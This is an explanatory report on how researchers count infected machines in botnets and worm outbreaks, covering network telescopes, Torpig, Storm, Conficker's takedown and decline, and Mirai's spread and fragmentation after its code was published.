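A network telescope is a block of internet addresses that no computer uses. No one has a legitimate reason to send traffic there, so most of what arrives comes from faulty equipment, victims of attacks that used forged addresses, or machines scanning at random.

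Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2004), in *Network Telescopes*, calculated how soon a telescope detects a scanning machine. Suppose that the telescope covers a fraction p of all addresses and that the machine sends n probes to random addresses. Each probe misses the telescope with probability 1 − p, and all of them miss with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of detecting the machine is therefore:

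1 − (1 − p)^n

A large telescope might cover 1/256 of the roughly 4.3 billion addresses in IPv4, the most widely used addressing system. A machine that sends 10 probes a second sends 600 in a minute, so the telescope detects it within a minute with probability 1 − (255/256)^600, or about 90 percent. For a telescope covering 1/65,536 of all addresses, the probability is under 1 percent. Moore and colleagues give these detection times for a machine with the same probe rate:

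| Telescope's share of all addresses | Average time to first probe | Time to detect 95 percent of such machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 256 | 25.6 seconds | 1.3 minutes |
| 1 in 65,536 | 1.8 hours | 5.5 hours |
| 1 in 16.8 million | 19.4 days | 58 days |
| A single address | Over 13 years | Over 40 years |

The formula assumes that an infected machine chooses its targets at random from the whole internet. Worms that spread by email or USB drive do not probe random addresses. Code Red, which attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001, scanned at random. Code Red II, an unrelated worm that exploited the same flaw a few weeks later, sent only one probe in eight to a random address and the rest to addresses near its own. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and claffy saw no change in the traffic reaching their telescope when Code Red II appeared, and they could not tell its victims from Code Red's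 in their records.

Slammer, which attacked Microsoft database software in January 2003, was also hard to count because mistakes in its random-number generator confined each copy to a limited cycle of addresses. Many copies therefore never probed a given network telescope. Moore, Paxson and colleagues recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first 30 minutes, which they treat as a lower bound (*Inside the Slammer Worm*, 2003).

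A telescope count also depends on a rule for what to include. Before Code Red, between 100 and 600 machines sent unsolicited probes to the researchers' telescope in any two-hour period, so the researchers counted an address as infected only if it had sent at least two probes to nonexistent machines. By this rule, Code Red infected 359,104 machines in under 14 hours on 19 July. That afternoon, a campus router began blocking the worm's traffic and cut off the main monitor. The researchers filled the gap with the router's own sampled records and data from two smaller telescopes.

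### Honeypots, scans, sinkholes and infiltration

A honeypot is a decoy machine that researchers leave open to attack. Against a worm that scans at random, it works like a network telescope with a single address. If 359,000 machines each sent 11 probes a second, as Code Red's did, a probe would reach the honeypot about every 18 minutes. Researchers would detect the outbreak within the hour but identify only about 80 of the machines in a day. They mainly use honeypots to capture a copy of the program. As Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues (2009) explain in *Your Botnet is My Botnet*, researchers can then run the copy in a controlled environment and watch how it communicates with its command server.

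In active scanning, investigators contact machines and examine the replies. Between 24 July and 28 August 2001, the Code Red researchers probed 10,000 addresses a day, chosen at random from those the worm had infected on 19 July. The share of patched machines rose slowly until the worm began spreading again on 1 August, and then climbed from 32 to 64 percent. This survey measured how many machines were still vulnerable, not how many were infected. Many machines did not answer, and at one internet provider 81 percent of the attempts timed out.

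A sinkhole records machines that contact it for instructions, however they became infected. It misses those that are switched off, behind a firewall that blocks the connection, or contacting another server. Firms with different sinkholes can therefore publish very different totals. Network Computing's *Flashback Shows Need For Better Botnet Measurements* reports that counts of Flashback, a botnet of Macintosh computers, ranged from just over half a million to 1 million on a single day. One firm later reported that infections had fallen to tens of thousands, while another still found 700,000.

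Researchers can also infiltrate a botnet by posing as an infected machine. Many early botnets received orders through internet chat channels, where a new member could often see the names or addresses of the others. Operators then switched to servers that hide the members from each other, so joining no longer reveals how many there are. Infiltration still works on some peer-to-peer botnets, whose machines communicate without a central server. A program called a crawler requests a list of neighbours from each machine, then from each of those neighbours.

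### Torpig: addresses against machines

Researchers were able to compare the number of IP addresses with the number of machines infected by Torpig, a program that stole bank and credit card details. Each week, infected machines computed the name of a new domain to contact for commands. The operators did not register these domains far in advance, so Stone-Gross and colleagues registered the ones for the three weeks starting 25 January 2009 and ran a server that the machines accepted as genuine.

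Each machine infected with Torpig reported every 20 minutes and sent an identifier, usually computed from the model and serial number of its hard disk. The researchers saw 180,835 identifiers. In 2,079 cases, reports with the same identifier differed on details such as the operating system, which suggested that different machines shared it. Combining the identifier with those details gave 182,914 machines. The researchers then removed 40 that appeared to be simulated computers, which analysts use to study malware, and 74 that sent requests Torpig could not have produced, leaving a final count of 182,800.

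Over the same ten days, 1,247,642 addresses contacted the server, nearly seven times the number of machines, mainly because many internet providers lend customers addresses from a shared pool and keep changing them. One machine used 694 addresses. Providers' practices differ between countries. In Germany, 24,413 machines used 325,816 addresses, while in the United States 54,627 machines used only 158,209. Italy and Germany had the most addresses, but the United States had the most infected machines.

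Shared addresses, by contrast, lead to an undercount. A home router or office network can connect many computers to the internet through one public address. About 79 percent of the Torpig machines were behind a router, firewall or similar device. The researchers found 9,336 machines on private networks that shared 2,753 addresses, so counting addresses would have missed more than two-thirds of that group.

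The two errors did not cancel out, and their balance varied too much between countries and with the length of the count to give a standard correction. There were fewer than two addresses per machine in the Netherlands and more than 13 in Germany. There were 1.3 percent fewer machines than addresses when the count ran for an hour, and 36.5 percent fewer when it ran for a day. New addresses kept appearing at an average of 4,690 an hour, although more than three-quarters of the machines had already appeared in the first 48 hours. A running total of addresses can therefore keep rising when a botnet is hardly growing.

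Code Red shows the same pattern. Between 2 and 16 August 2001, Moore and colleagues saw about two million addresses spreading the worm, but at most 143,000 in any ten minutes. In many small sections of the network, they found up to 15 times as many infected addresses over the whole period as at the busiest time. They concluded that addresses do not accurately measure the number of infected machines over more than 24 hours. The one-day figure of 359,104 is therefore much more reliable than two million, though Torpig's daily gap suggests that even one day's addresses can considerably overstate the number of machines.

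### Ever infected, infected now, online now

Even when each machine can be reliably identified, a botnet has no single size. Rajab, Zarfoss and colleagues (2007) argue in *My Botnet is Bigger than Yours (Maybe, Better than Yours)* that the term "botnet size" is poorly defined. They distinguish a botnet's footprint, the total number of machines infected over its lifetime, from its live population, the number connected to the command channel at the same time. The footprint shows how widely the program has spread, and the live population indicates how many machines could carry out an order immediately.

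Neither is the same as the number of machines infected at a given moment, which is hard to observe directly because it includes machines that are switched off and send nothing. The Torpig data allow a rough estimate. About 49,294 machines became infected during the ten-day takeover, which leaves about 133,500 that were already infected when it began, assuming all of those came online at some point in the ten days.

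| What is counted | Torpig, January to February 2009 |
|---|---|
| Machines seen over ten days | 182,800 |
| Machines already infected at the start | About 133,500 |
| Machines reporting on an average day | About 114,000 |
| Machines online at one time, on average | 48,532 |

The daily figure is also an estimate, made by reducing the average of 179,866 addresses a day by the 36.5 percent gap. All four figures describe the same botnet over the same ten days, yet the largest is almost four times the smallest. The number of machines ever seen can only rise, but the number online rose and fell every day, peaking at 9 a.m. Pacific time, when many computers in both the United States and Europe were on.

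Rajab and colleagues found larger differences between counts of the chat-based botnets they studied. Footprints could exceed 450,000 when counted by members' names but were around 100,000 when counted by address. Live populations were normally a few thousand. Counting by name can inflate the total because, as the researchers observed, operators sometimes ordered infected machines to make copies of themselves and join another channel.

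During the takeover, the researchers had an almost complete view of the botnet, but Torpig's operators had not lost control of the machines. On 4 February, the operators distributed a new version of the program that used different domains, which ended the takeover after ten days instead of three weeks. They could do this because the program that had installed Torpig had its own command servers, which the researchers did not control.

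### The disputed size of Storm

Storm was a peer-to-peer botnet that sent spam. Kanich, Levchenko and colleagues report in *The Heisenbot Uncertainty Problem* that on a typical day a simple crawl would have found more than 900,000 identifiers and more than 300,000 addresses. They estimate that the true number of infected machines was probably under 40,000.

Many of the extra members were not Storm machines. Some were other researchers' crawlers, and some were fake members advertised by people trying to disrupt the network. Storm had also initially shared its network with ordinary file-sharing programs. Kanich and colleagues' crawler therefore contacted each member about every 30 seconds and counted it as active only if it responded properly to several kinds of message. At one moment on 20 February 2008, only 38,630 of the 290,262 members on the crawler's list counted as active.

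A flaw in Storm's code made it possible to check the crawler's test for active members. Storm's random-number generator could produce only 32,767 different identifiers, so a member with any other identifier was an impostor. Removing these impostors barely changed the count of active members, which suggests that the test worked well. The flaw also meant that many real machines shared identifiers, so counting valid identifiers would have underestimated the number of infected machines.

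Comparing 900,000 with 40,000 somewhat exaggerates the error, because the first figure is a daily total and the second is the number of machines active at one time. On the estimates above, a little over twice as many Torpig machines reported in a day as were online at once. A similar ratio for Storm would explain only a small part of the difference.

Brandon Enright, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier given a talk on Storm. According to CircleID, his statistics suggested that it had hundreds of thousands of nodes (members of the network). Storm may have shrunk between the talk and the paper, but stricter filtering could also explain much of the drop. In October 2007, Storm's operators had begun encrypting its messages, which cut off machines running the older version. Nearly 5,000 of the cut-off machines were still active at any one time in early 2008, and a count of Storm could reasonably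 include or exclude them.

### Doubling time

Early in an outbreak, the rate of growth may be more useful than the total. Doubling time is how long it takes for the number of infected machines to double. If a count grows at a constant rate from N₁ to N₂ over a time t, the doubling time is:

t × ln 2 ÷ ln(N₂ ÷ N₁)

An analyst with more than two counts can estimate the doubling time by plotting the natural logarithm of each count against time, fitting a straight line and dividing ln 2 by the line's slope.

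The line is straight only at the beginning. In the model that Moore and colleagues applied to Code Red and Slammer, new infections depend both on how many machines are spreading the worm and on how many vulnerable ones remain. If a is the infected share of all vulnerable machines and K is a constant, the rate of growth is:

da/dt = K × a × (1 − a)

While a is small, 1 − a is close to 1 and the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ K. Later, more and more probes reach machines that already have the worm, and growth slows. Including these later counts in the fit makes the estimated doubling time too long.

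Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) report in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of Slammer infections doubled every 8.5 seconds. Slides titled *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* show that this rate lasted for roughly the first 40 seconds, long enough for the number of copies to grow about 26-fold. The researchers' best early data came from an unused network at the University of Wisconsin. They scaled up the probes arriving there to estimate scanning across the whole internet, so the early growth curve measures scanning traffic, not the number of infected machines.

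A calculation from the worm's behaviour gives a similar answer. K should equal the number of probes each copy sends per second multiplied by the share of all addresses that belong to vulnerable machines. Slammer's copies averaged about 4,000 probes a second. With 75,000 vulnerable machines, K is about 0.07 per second and the doubling time is about 10 seconds. A doubling time of 8.5 seconds would require about 88,000 vulnerable machines. That fits the researchers' view that their count was too low, but the probe rate is too approximate to confirm it.

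The same calculation agrees less well with the published doubling time for Code Red, which is 37 minutes in *Inside the Slammer Worm* and about 40 minutes in the slides. With 359,000 vulnerable machines and 11 probes a second, the calculation gives about 13 minutes. With the slides' figure of 6 probes a second, it gives 23 minutes. A doubling time of 37 minutes requires about 4 probes a second, so either the average copy probed more slowly than reported or the published doubling time is too long.

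A doubling time is not enough to predict an outbreak's final size. If Slammer had kept doubling every 8.5 seconds, one copy would have become more than 40 billion in five minutes, about ten times the number of IPv4 addresses. Instead, growth slowed within minutes because the copies were competing for network capacity and running out of machines to infect. Slammer doubled about 260 times as fast as Code Red but probably infected fewer machines. Code Red's first outbreak ended partly because its author had programmed it to stop spreading at midnight and start attacking a White House website. Moore and colleagues believe it would otherwise have infected more machines.

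### What a count must state

A count can settle a forecasting question only if the investigators state whether they counted machines, addresses or identifiers, and whether they included those ever infected, those infected on a certain date or those online at one time. They also need to give the dates of the observations, their method, the versions of the program they included and how they removed impostors. If they extrapolated the figure, they should also report the number they observed.

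Who did the counting also matters. In March 2011, the European Network and Information Security Agency published a study of botnet size estimates. eWeek reports that the study found the estimates inaccurate because there is a lot of incentive to exaggerate.

Whether the Torpig botnet reached 100,000 machines depends on how they are counted. It did if the count includes every machine seen over ten days, but not if it is the average number online at once. Torpig would appear to have reached one million machines only if someone mistook IP addresses for machines.

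Low thresholds are no less vulnerable to counting errors. *AI Warning Signs*, the prediction-market question about self-replicating AI, requires 50 devices. If devices were counted by address, the single Torpig machine that used 694 addresses would count as almost 14 times that threshold, while 50 infected computers in an office with one shared address would count as one.

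## Why was Conficker contained but never eradicated?

Nearly a million computers were still infected with Conficker in 2014, more than five years after its author's last known command. Defenders had cut most of the botnet off from the author by taking over the internet domains that infected machines contacted, which they could do without the consent of the machines' owners. But they could not send the worm commands themselves, so removing it depended on the owners, who gave little help.

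### How Conficker found its orders

Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran analyzed the first two variants in *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*. Each copy got the date from a popular website, such as Google or Yahoo, and used it to seed a random-number generator. Because every copy of a variant used the same date, they all produced the same 250 domain names that day. Conficker's author could run the same calculation in advance, register one of the names and leave a file there. Every three hours, each copy of variant A that was online tried the names in random order until it found a file, so defenders would have had to block all 250 names to keep the file from reaching it.

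Researchers who had worked out how Conficker calculated its domain names could register them too, which let them count the infected machines and keep the author from reaching them. But they could not tell the worm to delete itself, as PlugX's investigators could in principle have done. A copy of Conficker ran a downloaded file only if the file carried a valid digital signature, and making one required the author's private key.

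| Variant | First seen | Where it looked for orders | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 November 2008 | 250 domains a day with 5 endings, such as .com | Spread through a flaw in Windows |
| B | 29 December 2008 | 250 domains a day with 8 endings | Also spread by USB drives and weakly protected shared folders |
| B++ | Mid-February 2009 | As B, plus a way to receive updates without a domain | Few |
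| C | Late February 2009 | From 1 April, 500 out of 50,000 domains a day with over 100 endings; also other infected machines | Blocked security websites and disabled Windows' safe mode |
| E | 7 April 2009 | Other infected machines | Installed spam software and fake antivirus software, then deleted itself on 3 May |

Most members of the Conficker Working Group used these letters for the variants. Microsoft called B++ "C" and C "D", so published figures for "Conficker C" can refer to either variant.

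Conficker's author was clearly watching the defenders. Variant A fetched a file for locating internet addresses from an outside website. After researchers shut off access to the file, variant B came with it built in. B++ appeared within days of the Working Group's public announcement in February 2009. Variant C then raised the number of domains generated each day from 250 to 50,000.

The longer list also had a cost for the author. Each machine with variant C tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, so it had a 1 in 100 chance of trying any particular one. If the author registered k names, the share of machines that would try at least one of them that day was about:

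1 − 0.99^k

One domain name would have reached about 1 percent of the machines, and reaching half would have taken about 69 names. But variant C also let infected machines pass files directly to each other, so reaching a small share of them might have been enough to start an update. According to The Rendon Group, some defenders thought the 50,000 names were a decoy meant to exhaust them and that direct contact between machines was the real threat.

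### How defenders kept the author out

The security firm FireEye had tried registering domains in advance against Srizbi, a spam botnet, in late 2008. It kept Srizbi's operators out for about two weeks, but then could no longer afford the registrations, and the operators regained control.

The effort against Conficker nearly ran into the same problem. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) recounts how the company Support Intelligence was registering 500 domains a day, largely at its own expense. On 28 January 2009, it asked for help from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names. ICANN waived its fees, and the companies that ran .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz agreed to block the names themselves. China agreed to do the same for .cn. When the Working Group announced itself on 12 February, it had registered every Conficker domain for the next ten days.

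Because of Variant C, the group had less than three weeks to persuade more than 100 domain registries, most of them national, to cooperate. Some would not block a name without a court order, even though the list of names changed every day. Some of the randomly generated names also matched existing websites. One name on the list for 13 March belonged to Southwest Airlines, and millions of infected machines might have overwhelmed its site if the airline had not redirected the traffic to a sinkhole. Piscitello concluded that this kind of blocking does not scale, because a malware author can lengthen the list far more easily than defenders can recruit registries.

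The group also made mistakes. In March it failed to register a few of the domain names for variants A and B, and machines that contacted them upgraded to variant C. The Rendon Group gives the number of missed names as two in one passage and three in another. Some machines had already upgraded on 5 March, before the missed registrations whose dates are known, so the worm's author may have had another way to upgrade them. In all, nearly a million machines moved to variant C.

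On 1 April, variant C began using its longer list of domain names, and nothing happened. The Rendon Group writes that defenders had blocked all the names, but this is hard to reconcile with the refusal of some registries to block them. A week later, the worm's author sent variant E to machines running C through direct connections between infected machines. The Working Group's blocking had not ended the author's control over those machines.

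Variant E installed the spam program Waledac and fake antivirus software that frightened people into paying for it. Variant E's author had programmed it to delete itself on 3 May, leaving variant C in place. Someone who could do that could probably also have sent the same machines an update that removed C.

The fake antivirus software may be the best clue to Conficker's purpose. Porras and his co-authors found that variant A had already tried to download such a program in 2008. Analysts also suggested that Conficker was a government weapon, a test of the world's defences or a decoy for other malware, but fraud fits the behaviour of both the first and last variants.

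All but one of the Working Group members whom The Rendon Group interviewed thought they had at least partly succeeded in slowing the worm and preventing a major attack. This success is less certain than their admitted failure to clean the infected machines. The Rendon Group's report acknowledges that the worm's author did not seem to have tried very hard, and interviewees thought a determined author would have found a gap in the blocking. No major attack happened, but that may be because the author preferred to avoid attention.

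### Between 3 million and 15 million machines

Estimates of Conficker's size differ mainly because some are running totals of infected addresses and others include only the addresses active at the time. By late January 2009, Porras and his co-authors had recorded 4.7 million addresses infected with variant A and 6.7 million with variant B since they began monitoring, or about 11 million in total. In early February, under 1 million addresses with variant A and under 3 million with variant B were active, or less than 4 million in total. The researchers thought most figures in the press were too high.

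The highest estimate, 15 million machines, came from an employee of the security firm F-Secure, which had proposed calculating the total from a counter in the worm. Each copy counted the machines it had infected and sent that number when it checked for instructions. But Porras and colleagues found that adding up these numbers gave vastly inflated totals. For variant A, copies at 2.4 million addresses in the seven countries with the most infected addresses reported about 120 million infections.

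The likely reason is that Conficker closed the Windows flaw to other malware but left it open to itself, so copies could infect the same machine repeatedly and count it each time. F-Secure's method used only the highest count from each address, which would reduce the error but not remove it. If the 15 million figure came from this method, it is probably much too high.

Two good instruments could also record very different sets of addresses on the same day. *Conficker/Conflicker/Downadup as seen from the UCSD Network Telescope* (Aben, 2009) compared a telescope with a sinkhole on 25 January 2009. The telescope recorded 1.27 million addresses and the sinkhole 1.51 million, for a combined total of about 2.2 million, but only 580,722 appeared in both.

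The overlap allows a rough estimate of how many addresses both instruments missed. If each had recorded a random sample of the same population, the total would be:

1.27 million × 1.51 million ÷ 0.58 million ≈ 3.3 million

The samples were not really random. Some of the scanning came from other malware, and firewalls could hide a machine from one instrument or both. Still, the result is close to the number of active addresses that Porras and colleagues estimated a week or two later.

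By late 2009, the published figures had moved closer together. Piscitello cites an October estimate of about 7 million infected systems from the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit group that tracked the worm. In December, *Conficker may be forgotten, but it's not gone* (DiMino, 2009) announced new Shadowserver statistics on a "6.5M node botnet". The Rendon Group gives about 6 million addresses for variants A and B, and between 5 and 13 million computers. Thirteen million computers would mean about two per address, while 5 million would mean that some computers used more than one address. The evidence supports about 6 or 7 million addresses at that time, but the number of computers could have been higher or lower.

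### Six years of cleaning up

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) uses the Working Group's sinkhole logs from February 2009 to September 2014 to measure how quickly the infections disappeared in 62 countries. It also examines whether national clean-up campaigns helped.

The researchers averaged hourly counts of IP addresses because changing addresses would have distorted a comparison between countries. This missed machines that were switched off, but a steady undercount does not affect the rate of decline. They discarded the tenth of weekly values furthest from the trend, mainly because the sinkholes had sometimes been offline. They also divided each country's count by its number of broadband subscribers.

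The number of infections in a typical country kept growing until about the end of 2010, nearly two years after defenders began blocking the domains. After that, it fell by a roughly constant percentage each week. If H is the number at the peak, the number t weeks later is:

H × e^(−γt)

The median rate of decline, γ, was 0.009 per week. At that rate, the number of infections falls by 1 − e^(−0.009 × 52), or 37 percent, in a year and halves about every 18 months. Infections fell by about 23 percent a year in the slowest countries and by more than 50 percent in the fastest. At the median rate, about 17 percent of the infections present at the end of 2010 would have remained in September 2014. That fits the remaining total of nearly a million if the worldwide peak was about 6 million.

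National campaigns made no visible difference to how quickly Conficker declined. Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands all had programmes in which internet providers told customers about infections and helped to remove them. Their rates of decline were scattered among those of the other countries. A statistical test gave a p-value of 0.54, which means that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about half the time.

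So few countries ran campaigns that the test could easily have missed a modest effect. Staff at the German programme told the researchers that much of the country's response to Conficker had come before the programme opened in 2010. Providers may have thought a botnet that received no orders was too harmless to justify the cost of contacting customers. The result is good evidence that the campaigns did not greatly speed up the removal of Conficker, but much weaker evidence of how they would work against an active threat.

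Differences in software piracy and digital development (an index of infrastructure, use and skills) explained more, together accounting for 78 percent of the variation between countries in peak infections per user of the vulnerable Windows versions. Other things being equal, countries with high piracy had peaks about 5.5 times as high as those with low piracy. People with unlicensed copies often turned off automatic updates, which would have delivered both the patch and Microsoft's removal tool. In many countries, the number of infections fell more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, so much of the decline may have come from people replacing old computers.

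Conficker could reinfect computers that had been cleaned. *KYE Conficker*, written by Felix Leder and Tillmann Werner for the Honeynet Project, a security research group, mentions organisations whose computers became reinfected after a restart. People who saved files to a USB drive before cleaning a computer could reinfect it from that drive. Two North American internet providers told Asghari and colleagues that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others were soon reinfected.

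The latest published sinkhole figure appears to date from about 2015, when DomainTools reported more than 700,000 infected addresses. That is close to the number expected from the earlier rate of decline. In 2017, CyberScoop reported a total of over 1 million infections from the security firm Trend Micro. Trend Micro's count did not use the sinkholes, so the higher number does not show that Conficker was growing again.

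### What survival after a takedown proves

The Srizbi botnet survived a takedown because its operators regained control of the infected machines. Most of Conficker also survived a takedown, but without its author, because each copy could find and infect other computers without orders. In May 2009, after the last known update, Symantec estimated that the worm was still infecting 50,000 machines a day, some of them for a second time. A botnet's survival after a takedown therefore doesn't show whether anyone still controls it.

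Conficker lasted because enough old, unpatched computers remained in use. Defenders could not reach the infected machines, and many owners had little reason to act. The worm dwindled as people cleaned or replaced those computers. Its survival is weak evidence that it could withstand new countermeasures, because every improvement had come from its author and it did not change after April 2009.

A botnet's silence does not prove that its author has lost control. Mikko Hypponen of F-Secure thought Conficker appeared to be a "headless botnet" (quoted in Prince, 2010, *Conficker*). In Dark Reading's *Conficker Showdown*, DiMino compared it to an idling engine that somebody could still put into gear. DiMino's comparison was probably the better one for the machines with variant C, which were found at 300,000 to 400,000 addresses in December 2009. Those machines could still pass signed files to each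 other, so anyone with the author's key could probably have sent them orders.

Keeping the author locked out of variants A and B also took continuing work. The two variants used different lists of domain names, so defenders had to deal with 500 names a day, or more than 180,000 a year, for as long as infected machines remained. By 2010, some national registries had said they would no longer block names for variant C. Because this kind of takedown has no natural end, a forecasting question about survival "after the takedown" needs a fixed starting date.

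A surviving Conficker infection can indicate that a computer is exposed to other malware, even if the worm receives no orders. Asghari and colleagues compared the Conficker logs with those of GameoverZeus, a more recent and more serious botnet. Over six weeks in late 2014, about 15 percent of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus also appeared in the Conficker logs. Matching the addresses day by day reduced the overlap to 6 percent, which the researchers still considered substantial. Conficker did not necessarily cause the GameoverZeus infections, since a computer that had gone years without security updates was vulnerable to both.

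Anyone asking whether Conficker survived should therefore specify whether survival requires remaining infections, new infections or new orders. Variant E counts as a new order if the period starts on 12 February 2009, when the Working Group announced itself. If it starts on 1 June 2009, The Rendon Group's account, completed a year later, records no new orders. It would have been harder to settle whether a million machines were still infected in September 2014, because the published figure is "nearly a million" and is based on counts of addresses.

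## What can be counted once malware's source code is public?

Only Conficker's author could update that worm, but Mirai's author deliberately gave up exclusive control. On 30 September 2016, about two months after the botnet appeared, someone using the name Anna-senpai published Mirai's source code on a hacking forum, and other people used it to build their own botnets. Researchers could still count the devices running some version of Mirai, but they could no longer tell from the total how many any one operator controlled.

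### How Mirai spread

Antonakakis and colleagues used the published code to work out how Mirai spread. An infected device, or bot, probed random internet addresses to find devices that accepted logins through Telnet, an old protocol for typing commands on another machine. When a device answered, the bot tried ten username and password pairs, picked at random from a list of 62 that were common or factory-set. If one worked, the bot sent the device's address and login to a report server. A separate program, the loader, then logged in, identified the type of device and made it download and run a matching version of Mirai. The new bot then began scanning for other devices and waited for orders to attack.

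The operator ran both the report server and the loader, so a Mirai bot passed on an address and a password, and the operator's equipment did the copying. The Morris worm needed no such servers. Bursztein, who co-wrote the Mirai study, calls Mirai "a self-propagating worm" in *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*, but it does not meet Spafford's definition. Shutting down the loader should have stopped that botnet from growing, although the existing bots could still have attacked on command.

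The first day's figures also suggest that the operator drove the spread. On 1 August 2016, a single address at a hosting company scanned the internet for about two hours. Forty minutes later, 834 devices began scanning within one minute, and within ten minutes the total was 11,000. The loader was probably working through logins that the first scan had found. After 20 hours, Mirai had infected 64,500 devices. The study gives an early doubling time of about 75 minutes, but that rate cannot have lasted all day, because it would have taken the total from 11,000 to 64,500 in little more than three hours. The researchers suggest that a bottleneck in the loader may have helped to slow Mirai down.

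### Why restarting a device was not enough

Mirai deleted its own file once it was running, so a restart cleared it from the device. But the device still had the same password and open login service, and other bots were still scanning.

The researchers' data allow a rough estimate of how soon a Mirai bot would get into a vulnerable device. Their network telescope covered 4.7 million unused addresses and received 116.2 billion Mirai probes between 1 August 2016 and 28 February 2017. That is about 24,700 probes per address in 212 days, or one every 12 minutes. A bot that tries 10 of 62 logins has a 16 percent chance of trying any particular one. If a device accepted only one login on the list, a bot would therefore get in after about six visits on average, or about an hour and a quarter. The true time may have been longer, because some probes targeted other weaknesses, or shorter for devices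 that accepted several of the logins.

While Mirai was running on a device, it closed the login ports and shut down competing malware, including other versions of Mirai. A restart reopened the device to any of these programs, so the device could pass from one operator to another without changing the number of infected devices.

### How the researchers recognised Mirai

A shortcut in Mirai's scanner made its probes easy to identify. A request to open an internet connection carries a 32-bit sequence number, which is normally random, but Mirai used the address it was probing. Since a reply contains the same number plus one, a bot could recognise replies without keeping a list of the probes it had sent. A random number would match the address once in about 4.3 billion packets, or about 86 times in the 370 billion packets the telescope recorded. Before Mirai appeared, the researchers had seen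 only three addresses scan this way.

The Mirai probes came from 55.4 million addresses, over 90 times the largest number of devices active at once. Such totals are inflated because devices change addresses, so the researchers counted only the addresses that were scanning at the start of each hour. They treated an address as scanning if it seemed to be sending at least five probes a second across the whole internet, and stopped counting it after 20 minutes without a probe. The telescope covered about one address in 914, so it would receive a probe from a device scanning at that minimum rate roughly every three minutes. This method missed slower devices, and may have missed some that had paused scanning to guess passwords or carry out an attack.

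The telescope could show how many devices were infected but not what they were or who controlled them, so the researchers combined its data with other records.

| Source | What it helped to establish |
|---|---|
| Network telescope | Growth and size |
| 136 internet-wide scans by Censys, a scanning service | Types of infected device |
| 1,028 samples from honeypots and a public malware scanner | Changes in the code, and the command domains |
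| Records of domain lookups | Which command servers belonged together |
| A simulated bot that connected to the command servers | Orders to attack |
| Addresses that took part in three attacks | Whether the attackers were Mirai devices |

The attack records supported the telescope's results. Of the 12,847 addresses that attacked the website of the journalist Brian Krebs on 21 September 2016, 96.4 percent were also scanning with Mirai's signature. The share was only 71 percent among the 107,464 addresses that attacked Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, on 21 October. The researchers concluded that other kinds of infected machine may have joined that attack.

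### From 600,000 devices to 100,000

Mirai had between 200,000 and 300,000 active infections in September 2016. The number peaked at about 600,000 at the end of November and had fallen to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

The peak came from a variant of Mirai that, on 26 November, began exploiting a flaw in the system internet providers use to manage customers' routers. Deutsche Telekom, a German provider, suffered a large outage, and the researchers think its prompt patching best explains why infections then declined. Bursztein writes that the variant compromised 900,000 of the company's routers, but also that it knocked them offline while trying to infect them. The telescope never showed more than about 600,000 devices infected by all versions of Mirai combined, so many of those routers probably never became working bots.

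Internet providers may also have caused much of the longer decline. Between 21 September and 28 February, the networks where infections fell lost 232,698 in total, and three providers in Colombia, Vietnam and Latin America accounted for about 30 percent of that. Infections at Telefónica Colombia fell by 98.5 percent. Losses this concentrated suggest that some providers acted against Mirai, since device owners acting separately would be unlikely to have cleaned up one network so thoroughly. Unlike the defenders against Conficker, a provider can block the login port for all its customers without touching their devices.

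### One program, many operators

The code was changing before its release. The researchers found 24 different samples uploaded to the public malware scanner between 7 August and 30 September 2016. During those weeks, the botnet switched from fixed addresses to domain names for its command servers, and began to hide itself and attack rival malware. After the release, many people were changing the code at the same time. Between November and February, the researchers collected 48 new lists of logins. One variant could generate new domain names for its command servers, as Conficker could, and another scanned US military addresses that the original had avoided.

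The researchers extracted 67 domains and two internet addresses from the samples to work out who was running what. They looked up every address that each domain had pointed to, then every other domain that had pointed to those addresses, and repeated the process. Grouping the connected domains produced 33 clusters with no servers in common, the largest of which contained 112 domains and 92 addresses.

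The researchers estimated each cluster's size from how often customers of one large US internet provider looked up its domains. By this measure, the original botnet, cluster 1, was the largest in late September and early October, and clusters 2 and 6 then overtook it. Cluster 6, which attacked Dyn, peaked at 61,440 lookups in a day, compared with 58,335 for cluster 1. These figures count lookups rather than devices, and they come from a country that was not among the ten with the most infections on 21 September. The researchers say only that lookups may hint at relative size.

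When infections peaked at 600,000 in November, the original botnet was no longer the leading one, and there is no evidence that anyone ever controlled that many devices. The original operators probably controlled at most 200,000 to 300,000, the number infected in September before the source code was released.

### Which botnets count as one outbreak?

Even the number of botnets depends on how researchers group them. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 clusters using domain records. When they grouped the 484 command servers that had issued attack orders, they got 146 groups by one method and 93 by another. None of these figures is a count of operators, and the researchers say they could not conclusively link each cluster to a different operator.

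Bursztein argues that there were fewer operators than clusters, because some clusters attacked the same targets. For example, clusters 6, 15 and 26 all attacked the same company's Minecraft servers. This is weak evidence, because different operators could choose the same target. Twelve clusters attacked one router, and eight attacked an address that people often use for testing. Bursztein also thinks that some of the largest clusters sold attacks, and one customer could have hired two operators. Other evidence points to rivalry between operators, since 47 of the 484 command servers were themselves targets of Mirai attacks.

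A trial confirmed one of the divisions. The attacks on Lonestar Cell, a Liberian telecoms company, came from cluster 2, which shared no servers with the original botnet. Daniel Kaye, who wrote the variant that hit Deutsche Telekom, later admitted in court that a competitor had paid him $10,000 to attack Lonestar. Bursztein regards this as validation of the clustering method. The case supports separating cluster 2 from the original botnet, but it leaves most of the other clusters untested.

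There are three main ways to decide which infections belong to the same outbreak.

| Rule | Evidence it needs | Result for Mirai | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descent from the same code | Samples, or a signature in the traffic | One outbreak with about 600,000 devices at its peak | Combines rivals who had nothing to do with each other |
| Shared command servers | Domain and address records | 33 clusters, without reliable counts of devices | One operator can run several separate clusters |
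| The same operator | Confessions, or several independent links | Several operators, total unknown | The evidence often arrives late or never |

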